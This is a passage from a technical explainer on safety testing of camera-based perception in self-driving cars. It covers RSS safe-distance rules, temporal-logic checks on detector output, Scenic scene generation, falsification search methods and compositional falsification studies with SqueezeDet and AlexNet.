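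or zero if this comes out negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's acceleration during it, b is the braking that the rear car will at least apply, and B is the hardest braking by the front car. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10 + 0.25 metres while responding, by which time its speed is 21 m/s, and then 21² / 8 = 55.1 metres while braking. The front car stops in 20² / 16 = 25 metres. The safe gap is therefore about 40.4 metres.

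If another driver merges into this gap, the car behind has not broken the rule. The car behind must then respond in time and brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again, and it is to blame for a crash only if it fails to. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors prove that there would be no collisions if all road users followed the RSS rules.

Much of the criticism of RSS concerns its parameter values. If the rear car can manage only 3 m/s² on a wet road, the safe gap in the example grows to 58.8 metres. If instead the front car can brake at no more than 4 m/s², the gap shrinks to 15.4 metres. Koopman, Osyk and Weast point out in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) that a car has only uncertain knowledge of friction, slope and the other vehicle's brakes. Supporters reply that RSS leaves the values open on purpose, so that regulators and industry can agree on them. IEEE 2846,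 a standard published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumption that such models must state, but doesn't fix the values. This makes the assumptions visible, but a proof that uses the wrong friction value still doesn't guarantee safety on the real road.

Pessimistic values make the gap hard to keep in dense traffic. At 20 m/s, the gap is 40.4 metres, or about two seconds, and other drivers will keep moving into it. Less pessimistic values would shorten the gap, but the guarantee would then cover fewer emergencies.

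The more serious objection for a car that relies on learned detection is that the formula takes the gap and both speeds as known. RSS cannot calculate a safe distance to a vehicle that the detector has missed. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors treat sensing errors as a separate problem and propose combining several sensing systems that rarely fail together. The RSS proof doesn't establish whether cameras, radar and laser scanners fail independently enough, so this has to be measured.

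There is also the ethical objection that a crash the car didn't cause can still kill someone. The fifth rule partly addresses this. Under it, a car that could have stopped safely for the pedestrian in Tempe would have had to stop, even though she was crossing away from a crosswalk.

### Rulebooks

Requirements can conflict. Suppose a cyclist falls in front of the car, which can miss him only by crossing a solid line. If the specification requires both "no collision" and "never cross a solid line", the car violates it whether it hits the cyclist or crosses the line. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues proposed rulebooks in 2019 for such cases. Each rule in a rulebook scores how badly a plan breaks it, and a ranking determines which rules take priority. Here the no-collision rule ranks higher, so crossing the line is the better plan. The ranking can be partial, so it may not determine which of two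 plans is better. Choosing the ranking is a matter for lawmakers and the public as much as for engineers.

### Requirements on the detector's output

Although nobody can define a pedestrian, some detector output is obviously wrong, such as a car that disappears for a tenth of a second and then comes back. Engineers can check for such faults without labels. STL is awkward for this because it works on a fixed set of signals, and a detector may report three objects in one frame and five in the next.

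Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) adds the quantifiers "for every object" and "there is an object", as well as a way to store a frame's time so that a formula can compare it with the times of later frames. Arizona State University's *Systems and methods for evaluating perception systems for autonomous vehicles*, a patent on the method, also gives formulas a quality value that works much like the robustness value. Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), by Hekmatnejad and colleagues, adds geometry, so a formula can require, for instance, that an object's box overlap its own box in the following frames.

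One of their STPL formulas requires a newly reported object to persist:

□ ∀id₁@x. ( (⊙ ∀id₃. id₁ ≠ id₃) ⇒ □( (τ − x ≤ 1 ∧ F − x ≤ 2) ⇒ ∃id₂. id₁ = id₂ ) )

The formula applies to every object id₁ in every frame, and x stores the moment of that frame. The symbol ⊙ means "in the previous frame", and the part containing it is true if no object in that previous frame had the same identifier, so id₁ is new. In that case, every frame up to one second (τ − x ≤ 1) and two frames (F − x ≤ 2) later must contain an object with that identifier.

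Hekmatnejad and colleagues found that SqueezeDet's output on six consecutive KITTI frames violated this formula. It also violated a requirement that an object keep its class, because a cyclist's label changed to pedestrian in the third frame. The researchers had assigned the identifiers by hand, and some objects' identifiers changed between frames, which can trigger a violation. But the persistence failure was real, because in the first frame SqueezeDet drew a pedestrian box inside the cyclist's box, probably around the rider, and the second frame has no matching box.

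*Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems* (2019) applied TQTL to two widely used detectors, SqueezeDet and YOLO. According to a 2019 article by the University of Southern California's Viterbi School of Engineering, the most common faults were missed and misclassified objects, and phantoms were also common. In one case the detector mistook a cyclist seen from behind for a pedestrian because the tyre looked like a thin vertical line. The article shows that the method finds faults, but it gives no error rates.

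A check can easily be too strict. The persistence formula, for example, also flags an object that leaves the picture. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) therefore exempts objects near the image edge and requires any other object with a confidence above 0.8 to have been in the previous frame with a confidence above 0.7. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van would still break this rule, even if the detector worked correctly. The Arizona State patent loosens a rule about cyclists so that, for five frames, the detector must either keep reporting the cyclist or report a pedestrian within 40 pixels of the same place. The patent's example output then passes, but so would a detector that keeps confusing cyclists with pedestrians.

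PerceMon took about half a millisecond per frame to check its formula with ten objects in view. That is fast enough for use while driving, which is discussed in "Checking the assumptions on the road". Balakrishnan and colleagues report only computing times, not how many faults the tool found.

A detector's output can also be consistent but wrong. A detector that misses a vehicle in every frame passes the persistence check, because the vehicle never receives an identifier that could be lost. BEVFusion's 16-second miss on Argoverse 2 could have passed for this reason. A phantom that stays in place for 19 seconds would also pass, because the check measures only whether a detection persists.

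## Describing road scenes so that they can be searched

A falsification tool chooses which images to try by varying the scene, for instance the position of the car ahead, and leaves the pixels to a renderer. Setting each pixel at random would never, in practice, produce a road, because almost all of the 256^1,800,000 possible camera images look like coloured static. Slightly changing the pixels of a photograph keeps the road, but the result doesn't show an engineer which traffic situations are dangerous.

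### From pixels to three numbers

Dreossi and colleagues take images of a single car on a two-lane desert highway and vary only the car's sideways position, its distance from the camera and the brightness of the picture. Each of the three is a number from 0 to 1, so every scene is a point in a cube. This cube is a semantic feature space, a description of scenes by a few meaningful quantities. The point (0, 0, 0) stands for a dark picture with the car close by on the left. At (1, 0, 0) the car is on the right instead, and at (1, 1, 1) it is also far away and the picture is bright.

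An abstraction function, α, maps each image to a point in the cube, and a second function, γ, implemented by the renderer, maps the point back to the image. The two functions are inverses only because everything else in the scene stays fixed. If one image showed a red car and another showed a blue car in the same place, α would map both to the same point and γ could return only one of them, so colour would have to be added as a fourth dimension.

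A search mostly needs γ, because it picks a point, renders the image and runs the network on it. The right answer is already known because the renderer put the car there. In steps of 0.01, the cube has 101³ points, or about 1.03 million. At SqueezeDet's 57.2 images a second, a detector could process them all in about five hours. With three more dimensions, such as the car's colour, its heading and the height of the sun, a grid with the same step size would have about a trillion points and take nearly 600 years. Larger spaces therefore need the sampling and optimisation methods described in "Searching for detection errors that cause collisions".

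The cube also connects the images to the car, because distance appears in both the images and the 5-metre requirement. If a model of the car's motion shows that a missed obstacle matters only between, for example, 20 and 35 metres, the tool can skip all other distances.

Any result applies only to scenes that the chosen dimensions can describe. Dreossi and colleagues found that AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, tended to recognise the car when it was in one of the two lanes but not when it was in the middle of the road. That is a useful hint about what the training images lacked, but no search over these dimensions could show how AlexNet performs in rain, or when the scene contains a lorry or a second car.

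The choice of dimensions can determine whether a search finds a fault. Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019), in *VERIFAI*, describe a toolkit that builds and searches larger feature spaces. In one test, a simulated car had to steer round traffic cones and a broken-down vehicle. The search found that the network missed the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed. It could find this only because the researchers had let the vehicle's colour vary.

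### Scenic and the badly parked car

The simplest way to build a feature space is to give every quantity its own range. This works badly for several objects at once. As Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) point out in *Scenic*, placing a dozen cars at random produces cars that face sideways or overlap. Their language, Scenic, lets an engineer write a short program that specifies how to draw a random scene and which conditions the scene must satisfy. One of their examples, a badly parked car, has four steps:

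1. Place the camera car at a random point on the road, facing along it.
2. Pick a random point on the part of the kerb that is visible from the camera car.
3. Pick an angle between 10 and 20 degrees, to the left or the right with equal probability.
4. Place a second car half a metre from the kerb point, on the road side, and turn it by that angle from the direction of the road.

Scenic's default settings supply any details that a scene description leaves out. In scenes rendered with the video game Grand Theft Auto V, for instance, Scenic sampled the car's model from 13 options and its colour from statistics on real cars.

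Steps 1 to 3 draw from probability distributions. Scenic also applies hard constraints, which every scene must meet. By default, objects must lie within the mapped area and must not overlap, and the engineer can add conditions with the keyword "require". A soft constraint must hold with at least a given probability. If the engineer requires a condition with probability 0.9, at least 90% of scenes will satisfy it.

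To produce a scene, Scenic first removes impossible positions, such as points too close to the edge of the road for a car to fit. It then draws complete scenes and discards any that break a constraint, a method called rejection sampling. In Fremont and colleagues' experiments, reasonable programs needed at most several hundred attempts, which took a few seconds. If the constraints contradict each other, the sampling never ends.

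Constraints also change the distribution. Suppose the engineer adds a requirement that no part of the parked car may overhang the kerb. For a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, the centre is 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 metres from the kerb. When the car is turned by an angle θ, its nearest corner reaches 0.9·cos θ + 2.25·sin θ metres towards the kerb, which exceeds 1.4 metres once θ passes about 13.5 degrees. Scenic would discard about two thirds of the draws, so no test would include a car of this size at 15 degrees, even though the program would still contain the range 10 to 20 degrees.

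An engineer can also start from a known event and vary its details. Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues did this with a collision in Tempe in March 2017, a year before the fatal one. A driver turning left hit a self-driving car after two lanes of stopped traffic had hidden the cars from each other. The researchers wrote a Scenic program for the scene, varied the starting positions and worked out how early a warning from the intersection would have to arrive to reliably prevent the crash.

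### Scenes that move

A closed-loop test needs road users that act. In Scenic, the engineer gives each one a behaviour, a small program that chooses its actions at every time step. The parked car could wait until the camera car is within 15 metres and then pull out. A behaviour can also contain interrupts, so that a car follows its lane but brakes fully whenever something comes within 5 metres. Scenic sends the chosen actions to a driving simulator, which calculates the motion and returns the new positions. The program therefore doesn't fix any car's path in advance, so the other cars can respond to the tested car.

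Scenic 3.0 added three-dimensional shapes and a check for whether one object hides another (Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2023, *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0*). Earlier versions ignored such obstructions, so they could label a car behind a building as visible. A detector that correctly reported no car would then appear to be wrong, and researchers had to remove such images by hand.

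Scenic 3.0 also accepts conditions in linear temporal logic, which is similar to STL but doesn't specify exact times. Vin and colleagues use a one-line condition to generate a hard case for a car that must give way at an intersection. The crossing car has to stay hidden until it is less than 75 metres away. According to the release notes, version 3.0 also no longer requires every object to be visible from the camera car by default, so older programs may produce different scenes.

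Scenic's *Supported Simulators* page lists CARLA and a simple built-in simulator that shows traffic from above, and *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for driving systems, adds MetaDrive. The main alternative to Scenic is OpenSCENARIO, the industry standard. *VAST* (2026), a test system for the open-source driving software Autoware, uses Scenic because its core language includes probabilities and constraints. OpenSCENARIO 1.x describes individual, fully specified scenarios, and version 2.0 added constraints.

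*Chat2Scenic* (2026) uses a language model to turn a plain description into a Scenic program, one component at a time. This makes Scenic easier to use, but a program can run without errors and still describe the wrong scene, so someone has to compare it with what the engineer meant.

### How other road users behave

The tested car's safety depends partly on what other people do. One common way to model them is to let them do anything within stated limits. Formal verification traditionally models the environment this way, because a proof then covers every real behaviour within the limits, along with many that never occur. But loose limits allow a car ahead to stop instantly. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* warns that such models produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless in practice. Tighter limits, such as the maximum braking that RSS assumes for the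 car ahead, remove many of these false alarms but narrow what the proof covers.

The other way to model behaviour is to make it random. One driver in Fremont and colleagues' Scenic examples starts to brake when a pedestrian is within a distance drawn from 4 to 7 metres, and brakes slightly differently at each step. Random models can give rare behaviour its proper weight, but nobody knows the exact distributions. Suppose engineers watch cars pass a bus stop 30,000 times and see a pedestrian step out in front of one three times. Their best estimate is 1 in 10,000, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 48,000 to 1 in 3,400. A collision probability calculated from this rate has at least the same fourteenfold uncertainty. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* therefore recommends including the uncertainty in the model.

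The choice of distribution matters less for falsification than for calculating risk. If a pedestrian steps out at a particular moment and causes a crash, that scenario is a counterexample whether it is common or rare, as long as it is realistic. The distribution affects how soon the search finds it. However, the share of simulated runs that end in a crash depends on the distribution, so it is an estimate of the crash rate on real roads only if the distribution matches real traffic.

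### Taking simulated failures to a test track

A counterexample found in a simulator predicts how the real car will behave. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) checked such predictions at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. They built a detailed digital copy of part of the site and ran the driving software Apollo 3.5 both in simulation and in a real Lincoln car.

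In one scenario, a car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, stops partway and then walks on. A Scenic program chose three values uniformly at random: when the pedestrian starts (7 to 15 seconds after the car), how far they walk before stopping (4 to 7 metres) and how long they stop (1 to 3 seconds). The requirement was □(d > 2.5), which means that the distance d from the centre of the car to the pedestrian must always be more than 2.5 metres. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the centre, so a pedestrian directly in front of the car could be just over 40 centimetres from the bumper without violating the requirement.

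Of 1,294 simulated cases, 2% violated the requirement. The researchers selected seven cases and ran each several times on a track with a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Track runs that violated the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, with only safe cases nearby | 2 | 5 | 0 |

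The track runs reproduced 62.5% of the unsafe results, including one in which the car hit the dummy, and 93.3% of the safe ones. Simulation was clearly useful for choosing tests. Only 2% of simulated cases were unsafe, and the team of about eight people needed half a day for setup and another half for some 25 runs, so picking track tests at random could have taken days without producing a single failure. The exact percentages are much less certain. Even if the eight unsafe runs were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the 62.5% figure would run from about 24% to 91%, and those runs were repeats of only two cases.

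Individual track runs often differed greatly from their simulations. In the one violation in a supposedly safe case, the closest distance was 1.94 metres, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. In another case, the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five track runs. Part of this variation arose because someone had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended.

To separate such effects from faults in the simulator, Fremont and colleagues measured the actual timings in four track runs and simulated each run again five times. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst mismatch between two runs in space or time. The simulations differed from the track runs by 5 to 11 metres or seconds, while repeated simulations of the same run differed from each other by about 1 to 4. A safe result in simulation would carry over to the real car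 if its safety margin were larger than the gap between simulation and track. The largest margin in the seven selected cases was only 3.45 metres, so none of the safe results guaranteed that the real car would be safe.

The study is weaker evidence about cameras, because Apollo detected obstacles from laser data and the researchers attributed only one of the six unsafe track runs to perception. That run was the only collision, and in it Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. The researchers attributed four other runs to planning, with Apollo switching between yielding and overtaking, and one to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path. They give causes only for the track runs, so a simulated failure and its counterpart on the track may have happened for different reasons.

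### Rendered and real images

For a camera-based braking system, the renderer is an additional source of error. Fremont and colleagues' Scenic paper cites earlier work in which detectors trained only on images from Grand Theft Auto V performed well on real photographs. This suggests that rendered images contain much of what a detector needs to learn, but it doesn't establish that a detector fails on the same scenes in rendered images as in photographs.

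Similar average scores on real and rendered images don't show that a detector makes the same mistakes on both. Suppose it finds 90 of 100 cars in real photographs and 90 of the same 100 in rendered copies. If it misses the same ten cars in both, a search on rendered images finds real faults. If it misses ten different cars, every miss the search finds is caused by the renderer, and the search finds none of the real ones. A useful comparison therefore has to pair each rendered image with a photograph of the same scene and check the detector's output object by object.

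Neural reconstruction makes it easier to obtain pairs of real and simulated images. A model trained on images from a recorded drive can render the same street from the original camera positions, so each rendered frame has a real counterpart. It can also render views from positions the recording car never reached, which a closed-loop test needs as soon as the simulated car brakes differently from the recording car. Those views have no real images to compare with, so a close match between real and rendered frames along the recorded path doesn't guarantee that the detector's errors are realistic away from it.

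## Searching for detection errors that cause collisions

A Scenic program or a cube of scene features defines which scenes a test can contain. A falsification tool searches these scenes for one in which the car violates its requirement. The search is done in simulation because finding one counterexample can take hundreds of runs, some of which end in a crash.

### Falsification as optimisation

Tuncali and colleagues treat falsification as a minimisation problem. If ρ(σ) is the robustness value of a run σ, the ideal result is

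σ* = arg min ρ(σ),

the run with the lowest value among all those the simulator can produce. In practice any run with ρ(σ) < 0 is a counterexample, so the tool doesn't have to find the lowest one. It simulates a scene, computes the robustness value, uses that value to choose the next scene, and stops when the value is negative or the time is up.

The car from the earlier examples travels at 20 metres a second, needs 29 metres to stop and must stay at least 5 metres from an obstacle. If the detector first reports the obstacle when it is D metres away, the car stops D − 29 metres from it, and the robustness value is D − 34. Suppose the detector reacts later in darker scenes, and the tool varies only the brightness.

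| Run | Brightness | First detection | Robustness value | What the tool does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 50 m | +16 | Tries another brightness |
| 2 | 0.6 | 46 m | +12 | Continues from here, as the value fell |
| 3 | 0.7 | 48 m | +14 | Returns to run 2, as the value rose |
| 4 | 0.4 | 39 m | +5 | Continues from here |
| 5 | 0.3 | 31 m | −3 | Stops with a counterexample |

A tool that accepts only improvements can get stuck at a scene where every small change raises the robustness value, even though a collision exists elsewhere. Tuncali and colleagues therefore use simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a scene with a higher value. It accepts a rise of Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the search. In run 3 the value rises by 2, so the tool would accept the scene with a probability of 37% at T = 2, but only 2% at T = 0.5. The search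 explores widely at first and later makes mostly small improvements. The method doesn't need a formula for how the robustness value depends on the scene, and nobody has one for a simulator that contains a neural network.

The value can guide the search only if it falls gradually on the way to a failure. Suppose the detector found the obstacle at 50 metres in every scene brighter than 0.35 and missed it in darker ones. The first four runs would all score +16, so the scores would not steer the tool toward darker scenes, and it would in effect be searching at random.

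### What each method learns from earlier runs

The main search methods differ in how much they use the results of earlier simulations.

| Method | What it uses from earlier runs | How it picks the next scene |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | Nothing | Every scene is equally likely |
| Halton sequence | Nothing | A fixed rule spreads the scenes evenly |
| Simulated annealing | The value of the current scene | A random change to the current scene |
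| Cross-entropy | The scenes with the lowest values | A random draw from a distribution that shifts towards those scenes |
| Bayesian optimisation | All scenes and their values | The most promising scene according to a statistical model of the robustness value |

A Halton sequence covers a range more evenly than random points, which leave gaps by chance. It writes the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on in a prime base, reverses the digits of each and puts them after "0.". In base 2, 1 becomes 0.1 (one half), 2 is written as 10 and becomes 0.01 (one quarter), and 3 is written as 11 and becomes 0.11 (three quarters). The first eight points fall one in each eighth of the range from 0 to 1, while eight random points leave nearly three of the eighths empty on average. For a scene with several dimensions, each dimension uses a different prime.

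Mathematicians measure such evenness by the discrepancy. For a set X of m points in a cube with sides of length 1, it is

D(X) = sup over all boxes B of | (number of points in B) / m − volume of B |.

A low value means that the number of points in every box is roughly proportional to the box's volume, so the search is unlikely to miss a large cluster of failures. It can still miss a failure that occupies a tiny part of the space between the points.

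Bayesian optimisation makes the most use of past results. It fits a model that predicts the robustness value of every scene not yet simulated and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then picks a scene to simulate where the prediction is low or very uncertain. The extra calculation is worthwhile when each simulation is slow.

VerifAI, the toolkit by Dreossi and colleagues, offers all five methods. The user supplies a simulator running the car's software, a description of the possible scenes, often in Scenic, and a requirement, written either in metric temporal logic, which is similar to STL, or as ordinary code. VerifAI sends a scene to the simulator and scores the resulting run. Because it treats the simulator as a black box, it can work with several simulators. The score can also be the network's prediction error. This error may rise before the car's behaviour changes, and so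 guide the search where the robustness value is flat.

VerifAI stores the counterexamples in an error table, with one row per counterexample and one column per scene feature. It then searches the table for patterns, such as a colour that recurs in many failures or a direction in the feature space along which the failures lie. According to Dreossi and colleagues, methods that use feedback are efficient at finding many similar counterexamples, while methods without it give a more varied set. An engineer would therefore choose feedback to find out whether a car can crash at all, but might prefer a method without it, such as a Halton sequence, to find out how many different ways it can crash.

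The test with the traffic cones and the orange vehicle used feedback. A network based on SqueezeDet estimated the distance to the cones, and the car began to change lanes when the estimate fell below 15 metres. VerifAI varied the positions and headings of all objects, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the car's cruising speed and reaction time. Dreossi and colleagues call the search efficient, but they don't report how many simulations it took or how many a random search would have needed.

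### Closed-loop tests with SqueezeDet

Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018) compared guided search with random search in *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*. Their simulated car relied on a camera and on SqueezeDet itself, which they had trained on KITTI and then on simulated images. The car drove between parked vehicles while a pedestrian walked out, crossed most of the road and turned back. The scene had 13 discrete features, such as car models, colours and the presence of fog, and three continuous ones, such as walking speed.

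Simulated annealing moves in small steps, which suits speeds and distances but not colours, since there is no small step from red to white. For features like colour, the researchers used a covering array, a short list of tests that contains every pair of values for any two features. With each continuous feature divided into four steps, there are 31.25 billion complete combinations but only 2,562 pairs of values, and 47 tests covered every pair. The researchers cite studies in which combinations of two to four inputs accounted for more than 90% of software failures. The tests can still miss a fault that occurs only when five features have particular values.

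SqueezeDet's errors depended on combinations of features. In one set of images from Tuncali and colleagues, it detected both a blue car and a pedestrian in blue trousers. When the car was white and the pedestrian wore white, it detected the pedestrian but missed the car. With a different model of white car, it detected the car but missed the pedestrian. A tester who changed one feature at a time could have wrongly concluded that SqueezeDet has trouble with white cars in general.

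The 2018 comparison used 20 trials per method, with 200 simulations in each trial. Collisions were easy to find because the controller was simple, so the researchers looked for runs on the boundary between safe and unsafe, where the robustness value is close to zero. These are narrow escapes or very slow collisions, in which a small improvement to the car might change the outcome. On average, purely random search stayed furthest from zero. Starting with the covering array and then varying the continuous features at random came closer, and replacing the random step with simulated annealing came closest. In one test from the covering array, SqueezeDet missed a white vehicle ahead, but the car happened to steer round it. Simulated annealing kept the same colours and models, adjusted the continuous features and found a version in which the car drove into the back of the vehicle. The comparison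 covers only one scenario and one controller, but it separates the benefit of the covering array from that of the annealing.

In a 2019 study, Tuncali and colleagues tested three scenarios, with requirements on collisions, sensor errors and comfort. In the first, a pedestrian steps out from beside a parked car, and the tested car again relies on its camera. Of 195 covering-array tests, 67 ended in a collision. Simulated annealing then started from tests that had passed and found 5 more collisions in 300 simulations. This rate is much lower, but the search had to start from safe scenes to find new collisions. Each simulation took about 40 seconds.

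The covering array also produced 67 violations of the requirement that no collision follow shortly after a sensor error. Only a collision can violate this requirement, so all 67 collisions came soon after a perception error. Some might have happened even without the error. The test timed the pedestrian's path so that the car was 1.4 seconds away when the pedestrian was directly in front of it. At the test's top speed of 30 m/s, the car travels 42 metres in that time but needs 56 metres to stop, even if it brakes at 8 m/s² without any delay. Identifying the collisions caused by perception would require running the same scenes again with perfect detection.

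The other two scenarios took place at an intersection. In one, another car ran a red light while the tested car, which had a camera, radar and a laser scanner, was turning left. The 58th simulation produced a counterexample in which the perception system misplaced the other car, so the controller predicted no collision and braked too late. In the last scenario, two cars turned left at the same time, and the goal was to find unpleasant braking. After 232 simulations, the search found a run in which the car released its brakes three times within 0.4 seconds, although a simple prediction showed no collision ahead.

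### Splitting the search in two

A closed-loop simulation is expensive because it runs the vehicle, the renderer and the network together. In the 40 seconds that one of these simulations took, SqueezeDet could process more than 2,000 single images at its published speed. Dreossi and colleagues therefore analyse the vehicle and the network separately and combine the results. They call the method compositional falsification, and it has five steps:

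1. Replace the network with a perfect classifier and find the situations in which the car meets the requirement. Call this set U⁺.
2. Replace it with a classifier that is always wrong and find the safe situations again. Call this set U⁻.
3. Subtract to get the region of uncertainty, U⁺ \ U⁻, which contains the situations that are safe with perfect perception but not with perception that always fails.
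4. Render images of these situations only, run the real network on them and collect the ones it misclassifies.
5. Simulate the complete system, with the real network, on the misclassified scenes. A negative robustness value gives a system-level counterexample. If the error does no harm, update the region and continue.

The first two steps need no images, so for the braking system they involve only the starting speed and starting distance. The engineer can also learn from situations outside U⁺, where the car crashes even with perfect perception, so a better network wouldn't help.

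A simplified example shows what the region looks like. A car brakes at 4 m/s² after a 0.2-second delay and must not hit a stationary obstacle. Its perfect camera reports the obstacle immediately from up to 60 metres away, while its radar reports it only within 30 metres.

| Speed | Stopping distance | Safe with a perfect camera | Safe if the camera never detects the obstacle | Region of uncertainty |
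|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 17.9 m | Starts beyond 17.9 m | Starts beyond 17.9 m | None |
| 35 mph | 33.7 m | Starts beyond 33.7 m | Never | 33.7 to 60 m |
| 40 mph | 43.5 m | Starts beyond 43.5 m | Never | 43.5 to 60 m |

At 25 mph the radar alone gives enough warning, so searching for camera errors is pointless. At 40 mph only images of obstacles between 43.5 and 60 metres away matter. With stronger brakes that decelerated the car at 8 m/s², it would need less than 24 metres to stop from 40 mph, and the region of uncertainty would be empty at every speed up to 40 mph.

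### Two braking studies

Dreossi and colleagues tested the method on the braking system with a camera and a 30-metre radar. The car started at 0 to 40 mph and 0 to 60 metres from a stationary vehicle, and the distance between them always had to stay above zero. They computed the two safe sets with Breach, a falsification tool for STL. The network was either AlexNet or Inception-v3, general image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

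To find misclassified images, they sampled 1,000 scenes from the cube of sideways position, distance and brightness. They used a lattice sequence, another even way of spreading points. The i-th of m points is

(i/m, {i·α₁}, {i·α₂}),

where α₁ and α₂ are irrational numbers and the curly brackets mean that only the part after the decimal point counts. They then interpolated between the results to get a simple function that predicts whether the network will recognise the car in any scene of the cube. On 300 random scenes, this function disagreed with AlexNet 8.7% of the time and with Inception-v3 17.3% of the time. It is accurate enough to suggest where to look, but each suggestion needs a check on the real network.

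The researchers took dim pictures with the car near the middle of the road, where AlexNet tended to miss it, combined them with speeds and distances from the region of uncertainty, and simulated the results.

| Speed and starting distance | Change to the picture | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph, 40 m | None | −24.60 |
| 27 mph, 45 m | None | −23.86 |
| 27 mph, 45 m | Obstacle moved to the right | +9.09 |
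| 31 mph, 56 m | None | −24.38 |
| 31 mph, 56 m | Obstacle moved to the left | +12.41 |
| 28 mph, 50 m | None | +9.93 |
| 24 mph, 35 m | None | +7.40 |
| 25 mph, 45 m | None | +7.67 |

The pairs at 27 and 31 mph are the best evidence in the study. Speed, distance and brightness were the same within each pair, and only the obstacle's sideways position in the picture changed. AlexNet recognised the vehicle in the new position, and there was no collision. The misclassifications in the last three rows did no harm. An Inception-v3 error was irrelevant for a different reason. It occurred with the vehicle 4.88 metres away, where the system uses radar and ignores the classifier.

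The size of the negative values is puzzling. For this requirement, the robustness value is the smallest distance in the run, so −24.60 means that the simulated car passed through the obstacle and travelled another 24.6 metres. The radar had detected the obstacle at 30 metres, so the car covered about 55 metres after that. From 25 mph, it could have stopped in that distance by braking steadily at only 1.1 m/s², or in about 8 metres by braking at 8 m/s². The simulated system must therefore have braked very late or very gently, and Dreossi and colleagues don't explain why. The same AlexNet errors would probably have been harmless on a car with normal brakes that reacted promptly to its radar. The study shows that the method can trace a collision to particular images, but it isn't evidence of how dangerous such errors are in a real braking system.

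The values also change abruptly. At 45 metres, increasing the speed from 25 mph to 27 mph turns a margin of 7.67 metres into a violation of 23.86 metres. Searching in small steps would give little warning of such a change, which is a reason to work out the region of uncertainty first.

The cow-detection system in the driving simulator has no radar, and Dreossi and colleagues searched it directly, without using the perfect and always-wrong models. They trained a small network on 800 images and validated it on 200, where its accuracy was 0.95, or about ten errors. They then varied the cow's sideways position by up to 4 metres either way, its rotation and the strength of the red in the image. They found a cluster of misclassified scenes both with a Halton sequence and with a regular grid, and one of the plots also shows an isolated error far from the cluster. When they ran the misclassified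 scenes in the simulator, most ended with the car hitting the cow, though they give no exact number. The network did well on its validation images but failed systematically in one part of the scene space.

### When a flickering detector is worse than a blind one

Subtracting U⁻ from U⁺ makes sense only if a classifier that is always wrong is the worst possible one. Dreossi and colleagues write that it is "expected" that every situation safe with always-wrong perception is also safe with perfect perception. They don't prove this, and even if it holds, perception that is sometimes right could be worse than both.

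A hypothetical controller uses a radar and a camera that takes ten frames a second. It brakes if the camera reports an obstacle in four consecutive frames. It also brakes if the radar has reported an obstacle for half a second while the camera has reported nothing, on the assumption that the camera has failed.

- If the camera always sees the obstacle, the car brakes after four frames.
- If the camera never sees it, the car brakes on the radar's evidence after half a second.
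- If the camera sees it in every fourth frame, there are never four detections in a row, and the camera is never silent for half a second. The car doesn't brake at all.

If the first two cases are safe, the situation belongs to both U⁺ and U⁻. Step 3 then removes it from the region of uncertainty, so the search never covers the images that would cause the crash.

Real systems can have similar weaknesses. In Tempe, the repeated changes of label disrupted the prediction of the pedestrian's path, and a single wrong label might have done less damage. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports that when the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds in highway tests, the car hit it in 27.3% of runs. The collisions happened after the vehicle had reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object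 and started braking an average of 0.6 seconds later than normal. The study doesn't compare these short gaps with a permanent miss, so it doesn't show that flickering is worse.

The objection doesn't apply to every controller. In the cow study, a single detection makes the car brake until it has stopped. An extra correct detection can only make it stop earlier, so when a cow is in the road, the worst case is a network that never detects it. If engineers can prove the same for their own controller, they can safely use the always-wrong model. Otherwise they need a model in which perception may be right or wrong in each frame. That model covers flickering detections, but the number of possible patterns doubles with every frame, from 1,024 for ten frames to more than a billion for thirty. Many of those patterns would never come from the real network, so the analysis may report crashes that cannot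 happen.

### Turning the search into a proof

The same five steps could in principle prove that a car is safe. Dreossi and colleagues say this requires a verifier that can prove safety properties of the vehicle with both the perfect and the always-wrong classifier, and a systematic way to refine the region of uncertainty until the analysis has covered all of it. They add that the procedure can stop, and the requirement holds, if it finds no component-level errors and the system-level verification proves that there are no counterexamples.

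The braking study meets neither condition. Breach estimates the two safe sets by simulating sample points, so the boundary of the region of uncertainty is also an estimate. The search would miss a dangerous situation just outside the estimated boundary.

The 1,000 sampled scenes don't cover the region either. If 1,000 random scenes contained no errors, one could conclude with 95% confidence only that errors make up less than about 0.3% of the space. On a grid with 101 steps in each of three dimensions, that still allows about 3,000 misclassified scenes. Inception-v3's error at 4.88 metres was a single point surrounded by correct results, so small pockets of error do exist.

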